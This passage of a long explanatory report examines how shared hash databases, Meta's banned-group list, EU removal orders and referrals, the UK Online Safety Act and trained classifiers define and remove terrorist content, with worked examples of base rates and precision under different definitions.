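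A member that finds a match decides what to do with the post under its own policies and does not have to remove it, though it must follow GIFCT's information-sharing agreement and code of conduct. In GIFCT's illustration of the process, the company that finds the match sends the post to a human reviewer before acting. Members do not have to use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025 but named only about two dozen services that had connected to the database or were connecting. TikTok, which joined GIFCT that year, was not among them, and X, formerly Twitter and one of GIFCT's four founders, left.

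This freedom matters most to large platforms with enough staff to look at each match. A small platform may have to choose between trusting the label and ignoring the database. Members can also tell each other whether they agree with a label, but by the end of 2025 only about 2 percent of hashes had received any feedback, nearly all of it positive. GIFCT does not report how members chose which hashes to review, so this feedback may not be representative of the whole database. Some errors may be impossible to check later because the company that added a hash may no longer have the original file.

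### Meta's list and its American sources

Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy defines a terrorist organisation as a non-state actor that engages in, advocates or substantially supports planned violence. The violence must cause or attempt serious harm to civilians, or significant property damage linked to such harm. It must also aim to coerce or intimidate the public, a government or an international organisation for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Meta also includes everyone on the two American terrorism lists. A cartel that wants only money would not meet Meta's definition, but it now enters the terrorist category through the American list.

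For a cartel, the change makes little difference to what users may say, because Meta also puts criminal organisations in Tier 1. It has more effect on whether the cartel can ever be removed from Meta's list. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, allows the company to remove a group that has given up violence and hate and no longer symbolises either. But a group on either US terrorism list, or on the US list of drug kingpins, is not eligible.

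Meta does not publish its list, arguing that publication would create security and legal risks and help banned groups evade enforcement. A copy leaked in October 2021, and The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced it with minor edits. The list named more than 4,000 people and groups. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries gave the SDGT list as their source, and many included passport or telephone numbers that also appeared there, which suggests that someone copied them from it.

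Copying a sanctions list brings in names that have little to do with violence, since governments also use sanctions to pressure foreign adversaries. Facebook listed the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company in the same tier as the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. Terrorism entries made up 70 percent of Tier 1, and most of them were Middle Eastern or South Asian. Facebook put right-wing American militias in a third tier, which it has since abolished, and let users discuss those groups freely.

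Facebook replied that it sorted groups by behaviour and applied its definition without regard to religion, region or ideology. It also pointed out that it had banned more than 250 white supremacist organisations, while the UN, the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and France had together designated 13. Those figures are a good answer to the charge that the company ignored the far right. Terrorist groups are also not spread evenly around the world, so the regional imbalance does not prove bias. But Facebook's reply does not explain the tractor company, which is on the list because of American foreign policy.

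A listing also affects people outside the group. The leaked document classed the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, as a violent non-state actor. In Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Dangerous Individuals and Organizations' list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021), some Oromo users said that they could not even mention the group's name on the platform, and that Facebook was silencing activists who did not belong to the group. These are users' own accounts, and Facebook's written rules did allow people to discuss listed groups neutrally. Still, the accounts show how hard it can be to write about a local conflict when one side is on the list.

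Facebook defended its approach partly by saying that it had to follow US law. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* argues that the law does not require the company to delete praise. American law prohibits "material support" for designated groups, and the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that this covers a service provided in coordination with a group or at its direction. A stranger who posts a compliment is neither coordinating with the group nor acting at its direction. Meta's later conduct supports this reading, since the company relaxed its rule against praise in 2023 without any change in the statute.

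Whether the law requires a removal also affects who can review it. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to hear appeals against its decisions, could not take a case if restoring the post might expose the company to criminal liability or government action. The Board could therefore examine fewer removals if Facebook attributed more of them to the law.

### How a list brings its politics with it

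Critics of list-based moderation argue that a platform that uses a list of banned groups also adopts the priorities of the governments that made it. Nearly all the hashes in GIFCT's early database, for example, related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other UN-designated groups, although far-right attackers were also killing people and publishing manifestos. In a human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT, the consultancy BSR reported a widespread view among the people it consulted that the database reflected a wider bias in counter-terrorism towards Islamist material.

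Raffish (2021), in *Defining the Delta Between Hashed Terrorist Content and All Terrorist Content*, names groups that were missing from the UN list, including the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division, the Continuity Irish Republican Army and Hezbollah. The Russian Imperial Movement was also missing, although the United States had designated it after at least one of its members carried out attacks in Sweden. The UN list records whom the Security Council has decided to sanction, and the Council can agree that a group is violent without sanctioning it. Raffish does not conclude that the list is biased. The bias arises when companies treat it as a catalogue of terrorists.

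The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List*, which combines the names from all UN sanctions regimes, carries a similar warning that inclusion does not mean that the same criteria apply to every name.

Jillian York, who works on free expression at EFF, argues in *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that most major platforms fall under US law in some way and face pressure to adopt US classifications of groups even where the law doesn't require it. As a result, people in other countries have to discuss their own politics under categories that the US government chose for its own purposes.

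### Douek's "content cartels"

A shared database also lets one company's judgement affect what users may post on many other platforms. Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels", meaning agreements between platforms to remove content or people together without adequate oversight. Her complaint is about accountability, and it would apply even if the list were fair.

Suppose a large platform wrongly labels a news photograph as glorification. A small video site finds the match and removes the picture. The photographer can appeal to the small site, but it did not write the label, and the company that did has never dealt with her. Even if she wins, the hash may stay in the database and match her picture again elsewhere. Douek adds that joint action can look like independent agreement. If five platforms remove the picture, people may assume that five companies examined it.

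Cooperation also gives large companies and powerful governments more influence over everyone else. A small firm is formally free to disagree with Facebook about what counts as glorification, but it rarely has the staff to review each case. York also criticizes the database's lack of external oversight and warns that any mistake in it is repeated across the web.

Douek supports some cooperation between companies. In one of her examples, Islamic State supporters began using JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that a young Polish man ran alone. He could have blocked everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT let him target known propaganda instead. The database may therefore have protected a good deal of innocent speech. Douek would keep shared tools, with independent oversight, for material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, but she thinks each company should decide openly for itself on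 contested categories such as glorification of terrorism. She also wants a successful appeal on one platform to correct the shared database, so that users do not have to fight the same removal repeatedly.

GIFCT has answered some of this criticism: it now publishes its criteria and a breakdown of its labels, and lets members dispute a hash. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT also worked with START, a terrorism research consortium, on recommendations for greater transparency and accuracy, which it planned to carry out during 2025. But only GIFCT and member companies can see the database, and most of it is still the kind of material that Douek would leave to each company.

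### The case for a published list

The best defence of government lists is that the alternative is often worse. Anyone can read the UN, American and British lists, find out when a group joined them and criticise the officials responsible. A company that relies on its own judgement can ban a group without telling anyone, and the group may never learn why. The Oversight Board repeatedly recommended that Facebook publish its list.

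This defence conflicts with the complaint about bias. If Facebook had banned only the white supremacist groups that governments had designated, it would have banned 13 organisations instead of more than 250. A platform can follow public lists closely and accept their gaps, or fill the gaps using its own judgement and lose some predictability. It could reduce the conflict by publishing the names it adds and its reasons, as the UN does. Meta's security argument against this is weaker for names already on a public American list, although publishing the rest might warn some groups that the company is watching them.

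Even a public list protects ordinary users less than it appears to, because the procedures for challenging it are meant for the people and groups on it. The Colombian guerrilla group FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, but the US government and Facebook both still listed it in the autumn of 2021. A Colombian who praised the former rebels' new political party could have looked up the American list and seen why her post was at risk. But she could not have petitioned the State Department to remove FARC, and an appeal to Facebook would have been about her post, not about whether FARC still belonged on its list.

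## Orders, referrals and partnerships between states and platforms

A list of banned groups doesn't identify which posts to remove, so governments also ask companies to remove specific posts. Their methods differ in how freely a company can refuse and in whose definition of extremism it applies. The table ranks these methods roughly from most to least binding.

| Channel | Who starts it | Can the platform refuse? | Whose definition applies? |
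|---|---|---|---|
| EU removal order | A national authority | Not before it has removed the content | The law's, as an official reads it |
| UK Technology Notice | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | No | The law's, as detection software applies it |
| EU "specific measures" | A national authority, after two orders in a year | It must act, but can choose how | A mixture of the law's and the platform's |
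| UK codes of practice | Ofcom | Yes, if it can show that other measures work as well | The law's, or a broader rule of the platform's own |
| Referral | A national authority or Europol, the EU's police agency | Yes | The platform's |
| Voluntary partnership | Governments and companies together | Yes | Whatever they agree on |

This is the legal ranking, but companies do not always experience it that way. A small firm may be legally free to refuse a referral but afraid to do so.

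### How a removal order works

The EU's Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since 2022, lets national authorities order a host to remove terrorist content. A host is any company that stores material for its users, from a social network to a file-sharing site. Each country chooses its own authorities. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), these include police forces, counter-terrorism agencies and media regulators, but rarely courts. A host has one hour after receiving an order to remove the content or block it in every member state. Authorities can also send orders to hosts based outside the EU that offer services there.

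*Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), which Ecorys wrote for the Dutch government research centre WODC, describes what the Dutch authority, the ATKM, does before it issues a removal order. The ATKM has no automated detection tools, so its staff search for material by hand. More than one reviewer normally assesses each item, considering its content, its context and, explicitly, freedom of expression. The ATKM then asks the police whether removing the item would disrupt an investigation.

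The ATKM estimates that about three quarters of the material it flags never leads to an order. Some of it is worrying but does not clearly meet the legal definition, and some has disappeared by the time an order is ready. In 2024 and 2025 the authority issued about 330 orders, a fifth of the EU total, and hosts obeyed almost all of them within an hour.

The slow and careful part of the process therefore comes before the host receives the order, and the regulation gives the host no chance to dispute the official's judgement before removing the content. FRA points out that a host facing penalties may comply even when it thinks the official is wrong. Smaller hosts, and those without expertise in fundamental rights, are likely to defer to the authorities completely. The agency recommends letting a host challenge an order before removal if it has a well-founded concern that the material is not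 terrorist content.

A host could use such a challenge to stall while a massacre video spreads. But the one-hour deadline applies to a three-year-old recruitment speech as well as to a live broadcast of a shooting. The people FRA interviewed agreed that some dangerous content has to come down quickly, but some questioned whether everything the regulation covers is equally urgent.

People can still challenge an order, but they rarely do. Nobody had appealed against a Dutch order by June 2026. The regulation also lets hosts and users ask an authority to scrutinise an order, but the European Commission's first report on the regulation, in early 2024, recorded no such requests. A Commission official told the European Parliament that there was "no evidence that the legislation has compromised individual rights." EDRi (2024), a network of digital-rights groups, concluded instead that people do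 not understand or use the safeguards.

The lack of appeals fits either explanation, because someone who posted real Islamic State propaganda is unlikely to defend it, and someone who lost a lawful post may not know how to appeal. The Dutch evaluation is better evidence, because the evaluators reconstructed the procedure and interviewed 28 people. They found no sign of systematic over-removal, but acknowledged that no court had ever reviewed how the authority interprets the law. Their finding also covers only one cautious agency in one member state.

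Countries use the power unevenly. German authorities issued 249 of the first 349 orders, all of them after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. EDRi suspects that use of the regulation has been politicised, though these numbers alone do not show whether the posts were lawful.

Orders have since become more common. The Commission's evaluation, published at the end of November 2026, counted about 3,400, or about 85 a month for the whole EU. The Brussels Times reports that, as of April 2025, the content came down after 92 percent of these binding orders. FRA's research suggests that one reason the others failed is that some hosts do not cooperate, and some outside the EU have never appointed the legal representative that the regulation requires. Authorities therefore send their orders to a limited number of companies, not necessarily those with the most terrorist content.

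The European Commission concluded that the rules had been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), a news agency report in an Emirati newspaper. The Dutch evaluators were more cautious. They agreed that orders get content removed, but nobody had measured how much terrorist content there was to begin with, and much of it moves to other platforms or encrypted channels. They could not say whether the law had reduced the overall amount or made the country safer. Earlier in 2026, the Commission had said it would consider revising the regulation based on the evaluation.

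### Two orders in a year

If a host receives two removal orders within twelve months, an authority can designate it as "exposed to terrorist content". The host must then take "specific measures" against such content. These can include software that finds and removes it, so a law about individual posts can lead a host to scan all of them. The host chooses the measures and must respect its users' rights when applying them.

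Two orders is a low threshold for a service with millions of uploads. The host cannot stop a stranger from posting a bomb-making video or contest an order before complying, but it can remove more material itself so that officials find less. FRA found that the prospect of designation can encourage hosts to remove legitimate content as a precaution.

The measures vary widely. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists the platform's terms of use, its ban on terrorist content and its tools for reporting posts. Most large platforms would have these without regulation. SoundCloud, a music-sharing service, relied on automation. EDRi infers from the company's report for 2023 that German authorities had required it to take specific measures, after which its automated tools removed 15,766 items. Users appealed 100 of the removals, and SoundCloud restored nine items.

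EDRi argues that the real share of mistakes must be higher than the 0.6 percent that users appealed. Appeals probably do miss many errors, since most people never file one. But 91 of the 100 appeals failed, so the number of appeals is not a count of mistakes either. EDRi also suspects that SoundCloud judged the appeals against its own terms of service as well as the legal definition, which the regulation encourages hosts to do. If so, some of the 91 posts may have been lawful, but the figures cannot show how many.

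The Dutch authority has never designated a host as exposed. Its evaluators called this a missed opportunity and blamed the lack of a clear framework for deciding when to use the power and how to judge the measures a host adopts. FRA also found that authorities need more guidance on assessing how such measures affect users' rights. Officials can therefore push a company to filter content before they have agreed on how to check the filter. FRA wants the Commission to issue guidance to keep specific measures from becoming general monitoring of everything people post.

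### Referrals and the threat behind them

A platform that receives a referral decides what to do under its own rules. Police forces, counter-terrorism agencies and Europol send referrals. Europol also runs PERCI, the online system that national authorities use to process referrals and removal orders.

Authorities rely mostly on informal referrals and keep binding orders in reserve, sending more than fifty referrals for every order. Legislators deliberately removed referrals from the regulation's provisions, as EDRi notes, but one of its recitals still allows countries to use them.

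German authorities normally send a referral first, wait 48 hours, and issue an order if the content is still up. EDRi argues that this undermines the case for the one-hour deadline, since material that can wait two days is hardly urgent. That is a fair criticism in routine cases, but it does not rule out an immediate order during an attack.

Germany's Federal Network Agency reported a removal rate of 79.6 percent for 2023, which EDRi treats as the share of referrals that platforms acted on. On that reading, platforms left up about one in five of the referred posts, so they did not comply automatically. The rate is still not far below the 92 percent for binding orders across the EU, though the two figures cover different countries and periods. The figures do not show how many removals were due to pressure, because many referrals presumably concern obvious propaganda that any platform would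 remove.

FRA's interviewees said that some hosts may remove content after a referral without any meaningful assessment, because they expect an order if they refuse. Google's experience in 2023 suggests that the wording of notices can also blur the distinction between referrals and orders. Google received no removal orders that year but took down some content after legal notices that cited the regulation. EDRi takes these notices to have been referrals, in which case the authorities were citing a binding law to support a request.

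The bigger problem is that a referral replaces the legal definition with the platform's. An official would struggle to justify an order against the post admiring a hunger striker. But a referral could have got that lawful post removed under a correct application of Meta's old "praise" rule. The woman who wrote it could have appealed to Meta, but she would have had no order to challenge. FRA points out that referrals lack the safeguards the regulation attaches to orders.

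The Netherlands is one of the few member states that use only orders, but the evaluators recommended looking into referrals, which would be quicker to prepare and give hosts more time to respond. They also recorded the objection that referrals shift decisions from public authorities to private platforms. They suggested examining whether the authority should be able to act against borderline content, perhaps as a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must handle first under the EU's Digital Services Act. That would be a much bigger change than adding referrals for terrorist content, because the authority would start reporting some of the material it now sets aside as not clearly covered by the law.

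### Britain's Online Safety Act

British law focuses on a company's systems rather than on individual posts. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Terrorism offences are among more than 130 "priority offences", which Ofcom describes as the most serious offences the Act covers. A platform does not break the law merely by leaving up one illegal post, but it might if its systems regularly miss such posts.

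Under the Act, platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. According to *The Bypass Strategy* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Media Law*, this means the company must have grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the person's state of mind, and no grounds to think that a defence would succeed. The article gives the example of a man who was convicted for joking on Twitter in 2010 about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. It took him more than two years to clear his name, and a moderator would have to decide in seconds whether the same post was illegal.

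In its draft guidance, Ofcom said that a platform does not have to decide whether any particular post is illegal if its own terms ban a wider category of content than the law does and it enforces them properly. Ofcom assumed that most services would choose this route, which the article calls the bypass strategy.

The article does not call for platforms to stop enforcing their own rules in place of national law. Judging criminal intent across millions of posts is impossible, and a global company would rather enforce one set of rules than a different one for each country. The article's concern is that a cautious company will drop exceptions for irony, reporting or personal testimony, because they are hard to apply and lead to mistakes. Assisting illegal immigration, for example, is a priority offence, and a platform could comply most easily by banning all discussion of people crossing the Channel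 in small boats, which would silence refugees. For terrorism, the equivalent shortcut would be to ban any favourable mention of a listed group instead of working out whether a post encourages violence.

Ofcom replied that its proposals did not ask companies to act against legal content. It said companies could set broader rules as a commercial decision and had reasons to meet their users' expectations. The article argues that this is implausible, since the threat of penalties is what makes a broad rule attractive. Parliament could not criminalise speech regardless of intent without violating freedom of expression, but it can give companies a strong reason to remove such speech.

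The article also concedes that none of this may happen, because companies face public pressure to leave posts up as well. In January 2025, more than a year after the Act passed, Meta announced that it would require more confidence before removing posts, which suggests that companies can resist the incentive to over-remove. Smaller companies with less money for lawyers may find it harder to do so.

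As one remedy, the article proposes that Ofcom publish model terms of service that satisfy the Act without going beyond it. A cautious company could copy them and know that it had done enough. The regulator would then be writing rules for private platforms, but at least it would do so in public. The article also proposes that Ofcom specify how much illegal content a platform can miss and still comply.

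### Ofcom's decision on hash matching

Ofcom sets out its recommended measures in codes of practice. The UK government explains that the measures are not mandatory, but a company that follows all the relevant ones counts as having complied with the law. A company that does something else has to show that its alternative is equally effective, so most companies would need a good reason not to follow the codes.

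Ofcom has decided to recommend hash matching for terrorist material. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, announced on 16 November that the government was laying the change before Parliament. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending automated detection to a wider range of harms.

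As Ofcom proposed it in 2025, the measure would have applied to large services with a medium or high risk of terrorist content and to file-sharing and storage services of any size with a high risk, according to a summary by the Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital-rights organisation. It included small file-sharing sites because supporters of terrorist groups store videos and documents there and post links to them on bigger platforms, a practice Tech Against Terrorism describes. Removing a stored file breaks every link to it.

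Baker (2026), who works for the Open Rights Group, expects that many small services will have to install the technology, block British users, or ignore the fines until Ofcom asks a court to block the site. He writes that the measure covers all file-sharing platforms. The 2025 proposal would have covered only those at high risk, so the number affected depends heavily on how services and Ofcom assess that risk.

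In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) raises the more basic objection that software has access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while guilt can depend on facts that are nowhere on the platform. He also argues that the law must let people predict, with reasonable certainty, whether a platform will block what they want to post. He contrasts the British approach with that of the EU, whose Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

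This criticism applies less to hash matching than to classifiers, because a person has already viewed and judged the file. But a match does not show why someone shared the file, and liability under British law depends on that person's intentions and possible defences. A match is much better evidence that someone broke a platform's rule against posting such files for any purpose. A platform that adopts the recommended technology therefore has one more reason to adopt this broad rule.

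Supporters who want the Act to do more are also unhappy because they think Ofcom is too slow and too averse to risk, according to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026). Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather evidence, consider human rights law and hear from companies before it acts.

Ofcom can go further and issue a Technology Notice, which requires a company to deal with terrorist content, where it considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). Early in 2026, it was still preparing its advice on how accurate the technology would have to be. Ofcom also monitors some companies closely without ordering removals. In October 2026, X gave Ofcom the first of its quarterly reports on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content.

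### When is a request voluntary?

Governments and platforms also cooperate outside any duty to remove content. In the EU Internet Forum, officials and companies discuss how to deal with terrorist material, and the Commission wants to strengthen this work. In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on crisis response recommends that certain companies keep a dedicated channel for the police to contact them during a crisis.

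Governments can use such contacts to press for more than the law requires. EDRi describes a leaked paper in which Germany, France and Italy proposed making social media companies do more against "harmful posts and disinformation", with a particular focus on Hamas. Posts can fit either description without being terrorist content. The paper was a proposal and not EU policy, but it shows how a request about a banned group can extend to what other people say about a war.

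EDRi calls referrals a privatisation of law enforcement. It argues that a commercial company should not decide whether speech is illegal, and that officials should not be able to avoid the procedure an order requires. Defenders reply that the company only applies its own rules, as it would if an ordinary user had reported the post.

That comparison leaves out what can happen after a platform refuses. An ordinary user can complain again, but the police may be able to come back with an order, and a second order within a year exposes the platform to specific measures. How voluntary a referral is depends more on who receives it than on its wording. A large company can accept the risk of an order, and the German figures suggest that platforms do turn down a fair number of referrals. A host with three employees might reasonably decide that keeping one stranger's post is not worth that risk.

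A better argument for referrals is that they allow a second opinion. Officials who send a referral invite the host to question their judgement before it acts, which an order prevents. If governments sent orders instead, some users would be worse off, because nobody outside the government would look at their posts before they were removed.

The other common defence of informal requests is that they are fast and that speed saves lives. This is plausible during an attack, when copies of a video can multiply within minutes and may inspire imitators, and it supports something like the British crisis channel. It is a much weaker defence of nearly 5,000 referrals a month, at least some of which come from authorities willing to wait two days for an answer. The Dutch evaluators wanted their authority to work faster, but they could not establish how its removals had affected national security.

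FRA has asked the Commission to clarify when authorities should use an order and when they should use a referral. One possible rule is that officials should refer only content that they could lawfully order a host to remove. Platforms could still disagree with a referral, but the police could no longer use a company's own rules to get legally protected speech removed. This rule would not address the pressure that critics see in Britain's Online Safety Act, because companies there have already written rules broader than the law and can apply them without a request from an official.

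## How a definition becomes a classifier

A company can write a rule that is broader than the law, but a conventional classifier is not trained on the text of either. Engineers give the program thousands of posts that people have labelled as breaking the rule or not, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common. The definition that the classifier enforces therefore depends on which posts were collected, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had.

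### Writing the instructions

Annotators, the people who label the posts, need instructions they can apply without knowing who wrote a post or why. Statutes rarely provide them. Macdonald and colleagues explain, for example, that the EU regulation counts training material on secure communication as terrorist content only if someone provided it for the purpose of committing or contributing to a terrorist offence. An annotator looking at a guide to encrypted messaging can't see that purpose, so whoever writes the guidelines has to choose a visible substitute, such as a group's logo on the cover. The logo is a sensible clue because the regulation treats a listed group's authorship as an important factor, but it also appears on a researcher's copy of the guide.

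Whoever writes the guidelines also has to settle questions that legislators left open, such as whether annotators should read a post alone or with the conversation around it, and whether a slogan belongs to a banned group if a wider national movement also uses it. In the hunger striker's case, an annotator might have to choose between "praise for a banned group", "political solidarity" and "neither". The EU regulation does not contain these categories, and two careful annotators could choose differently.

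Researchers who build datasets for training and testing classifiers define extremism differently. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded language, counts an ideology as extremist only if it promotes violence against an out-group. In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) base their definition on radical opposition to a political, social or religious system. Their scale has six levels, from negative or neutral content through radical views and propaganda to calls for action against others. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) defines an extremist as "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy".

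A man who rejects violence but wants to abolish elections would not be an extremist under the definition in *IYKYK*. He would probably rate "radical views" or higher on Riabi and colleagues' scale, and he would be an extremist under the third definition. That definition, used in a dataset published in 2025, closely resembles the one that the British government replaced in 2024.

### Finding examples and learning shortcuts

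Extremist material is rare, so a random sample contains very little for a classifier to learn from. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched 200,000 English documents from a public collection that developers use to train language models. They conservatively estimated that about 100 of them, or one in 2,000, contained extremist narratives or hate speech. At that rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 examples would have to search about two million documents.

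How developers search for extremist material affects what the classifier learns. Macdonald and colleagues describe researchers searching for words such as "Dabiq" and "Rumiyah", the titles of Islamic State magazines. This misses supporters who avoid those words. Other researchers collect everything from accounts that openly support a group, which brings in harmless posts unless someone checks each one. Often researchers check only some of the posts, or none.

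A contractor used keywords inspired by geopolitical events to collect the posts in Riabi and colleagues' dataset. Far-right material dominates the English and French posts, and jihadist material dominates the Arabic ones. A model trained to recognise ideologies in all three languages could score well by treating Arabic itself as a sign of jihadism.

A proxy is a feature that tends to accompany the label in the training data but is not part of the definition. Training rewards a model for predicting the labels, however it does so, and the model can therefore learn to rely on a proxy. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 training posts showing a group's flag are propaganda and the other 100 are news reports. A model that classifies every post showing the flag as propaganda will be right about 90% of them without having learned anything about incitement. If most people who post the flag on the platform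 are reporters or opponents of the group, the same model will usually be wrong about those posts.

Names and places can become proxies too. Macdonald and colleagues quote a warning from the researchers Fernandez and Alani that a classifier may learn to treat a town's name as a sign of radical content because an armed group controlled the town during data collection. After the group loses the town, the name may be a better sign of the opposite. Developers can weaken a proxy by adding counterexamples, such as news reports that show the flag, but only if they have already identified the proxy.

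### When annotators disagree

Riabi and colleagues knew little about how their contractor had labelled the posts, so they asked two trained linguists to relabel the French posts and many of the English ones. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the level of radicalisation was 0.50 in French and 0.26 in English. Kappa for how strongly a post called for action, the dataset's main label, was 0.43 in French and 0.13 in English.

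These figures probably understate how closely a well-trained moderation team could agree. The researchers deliberately left their instructions loose to bring out personal judgement, and both linguists were native French speakers, which may partly explain the weaker agreement on English. But the disagreement clearly affected the models' scores. The researchers used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result across the levels. A model trained on the contractor's French labels scored about 66 out of 100 against the contractor's own labels. On the same posts, the same model scored about 50 against labels that statistically combined all three annotators' judgements.

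Stricter guidelines would presumably raise agreement, but annotators can consistently follow instructions that don't match the law. If annotators must mark any picture of a banned group's flag as support, they may agree almost perfectly and still mislabel a great deal of journalism.

A developer also has to decide how to handle the remaining disagreements between annotators, usually by taking a majority vote. If two annotators call a post extremist and one calls it legitimate protest, the training file may record only "extremist", so the model gets no information that the vote was close. Riabi and colleagues also tried keeping every label and modelling each annotator separately. No method performed best against every set of reference labels, so they advise choosing one according to the model's intended use.

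Using a small team of raters can also hide disagreement. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, three raters from the same team independently labelled 839 anonymised quotations, 130 of them as extremist and 28 as terrorist. Colleagues may share assumptions that outsiders would dispute. With only 28 terrorist examples, a few different decisions would noticeably change what a model learns about terrorism.

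### The Home Office classifier and the base rate

In February 2018 the British government announced a classifier to detect Islamic State videos. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* (2018) put the tool's detection rate at 94 percent and its accuracy at 99.995 percent. ASI Data Science, a private company, built it with £600,000 of government money, according to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*.

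The Home Office also said that if the tool analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need human review. The Home Office and ASI later admitted to Channel 4 that this was a mistake. Fifty was the number of false alarms, and reviewers would also have to watch the correctly flagged videos, because they could not know in advance which flags were correct.

A tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the material is. Suppose that 20 of a million uploads are Islamic State videos. The tool finds 94 percent of them, or about 19, and wrongly flags 50 other uploads, so its precision is 19 out of 69, or about 27 percent. If there are 100 such videos, it finds 94 and still wrongly flags 50, which raises its precision to 65 percent. John Gallacher, in a chapter of Ganesh and Bright's *Extreme Digital Speech* (2020), works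 through a case with 100 extremist videos among ten million. The tool then makes 94 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, for a precision of about 16 percent.

The accuracy figure of 99.995 percent does not reflect any of this. In the example with 20 Islamic State videos, a program that never flagged anything would be correct about 99.998 percent of the time, slightly more often than the Home Office tool.

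Precision of 27 percent could be acceptable if people review the flagged videos. Reviewing 69 videos out of every million uploads is not much work, and Gallacher reports ASI's claim that one trained analyst could monitor a platform the size of YouTube. He describes the tool as a way of flagging videos for people to consider. But the Home Office also promoted it as a tool that platforms could build into their upload process to stop most propaganda before it reached the internet. If a platform blocked videos without review, nearly three quarters of the blocked videos in the first example would not be propaganda.

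A random sample is also an easy test, since few ordinary uploads look like Islamic State propaganda. Channel 4 asked ASI whether the tool made more mistakes with footage of the war in Syria. ASI's John Gibson said he did not know, but that the company had trained the model "very intensely" to avoid this. Suppose a million uploads included 5,000 videos of the war, and all 50 false alarms were among them. The error rate for those videos would then be 1 percent, 200 times the advertised rate.

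The 94 percent figure also depends on a definition. The developers trained the model on more than 1,000 videos, which Gibson described as a "canon" of official or quasi-official releases from Islamic State's media agencies. The training set may have left out supporters' homemade videos. Channel 4 gives the example of Kateeba al-Kawthar, a militant group in Syria that Britain has banned separately. Flagging one of that group's recruitment videos would be a false positive if the tool is meant to detect Islamic State propaganda, but correct if it is meant to detect terrorist propaganda in general.

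Someone also has to choose the score at which the tool flags a video. Macdonald and colleagues explain that developers can tune a model to make more of whichever kind of mistake they consider less serious. The law is little help in choosing the threshold, since a standard such as Britain's "reasonable grounds to infer" does not correspond to a particular score, such as 0.7 or 0.9.

### One filter under three definitions

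A filter's measured performance depends on the definition of extremism. In an invented example, a platform tests its filter on 1,000 posts about a conflict.

| Type of post | Number of posts | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incites violence | 40 | 36 |
| Praises a banned group | 60 | 48 |
| Expresses political solidarity | 150 | 30 |
| Unrelated to any of these | 750 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 |

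The filter flags 120 posts. Three people who disagree about what extremism covers would evaluate these same flags very differently.

| What counts as extremist | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement only | 36 of 120 | 30% | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Incitement and praise | 84 of 120 | 70% | 84 of 100, or 84% |
| Incitement, praise and solidarity | 114 of 120 | 95% | 114 of 250, or 46% |

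If only incitement counts as extremism, 84 of the 120 flags were mistakes. If praise also counts, 36 were mistakes, and under the broadest definition, which includes solidarity, only six were. The filter's precision is highest under that definition, so a platform could improve its precision without changing the software by broadening what it counts as extremism.

Recall, by contrast, falls as the definition broadens. Under the broadest definition, the filter misses 136 posts, 120 of them expressions of solidarity, and recall is 46 percent. An executive who saw only that figure might reasonably ask the engineers to lower the threshold to improve it, which would probably remove more lawful posts.

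The labels matter as much as the definition, because annotators could put the post admiring the hunger striker in either the praise row or the solidarity row. A company that reports its filter's precision also needs to publish its labelling guidelines so that outsiders can tell what the number measures.

### After the launch

A classifier becomes outdated as events, slang and the platform's own rules change, so companies retrain it. According to Macdonald and colleagues, Facebook's system improves by analysing posts that the company has already removed for promoting terrorism. This helps the system keep up with new propaganda, but a wrongly removed post can also become a training example. If the user never appeals, the next version may be more likely to flag similar posts.

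Some systems retrain automatically, and Macdonald and colleagues warn that nobody can then check the effects of an update before it reaches users. When the rules change, the old labels also need replacing, but *Policy-as-Prompt*, by researchers at Spotify, notes that relabelling existing data is often impractical. A dataset can end up with labels based on several years of policy, including rules that contradict each other.

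Ordinary monitoring may not reveal any of this. If a company tests its classifier on posts labelled under the same guidelines as the training data, a high score shows that the classifier reproduces those guidelines. It cannot show whether the guidelines go further than the law, or whether the annotators failed to recognise satire. To find out, the company would need lawyers or people who know the conflict to review a sample of posts again, including ones the filter left alone.

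### Matching and the missing context

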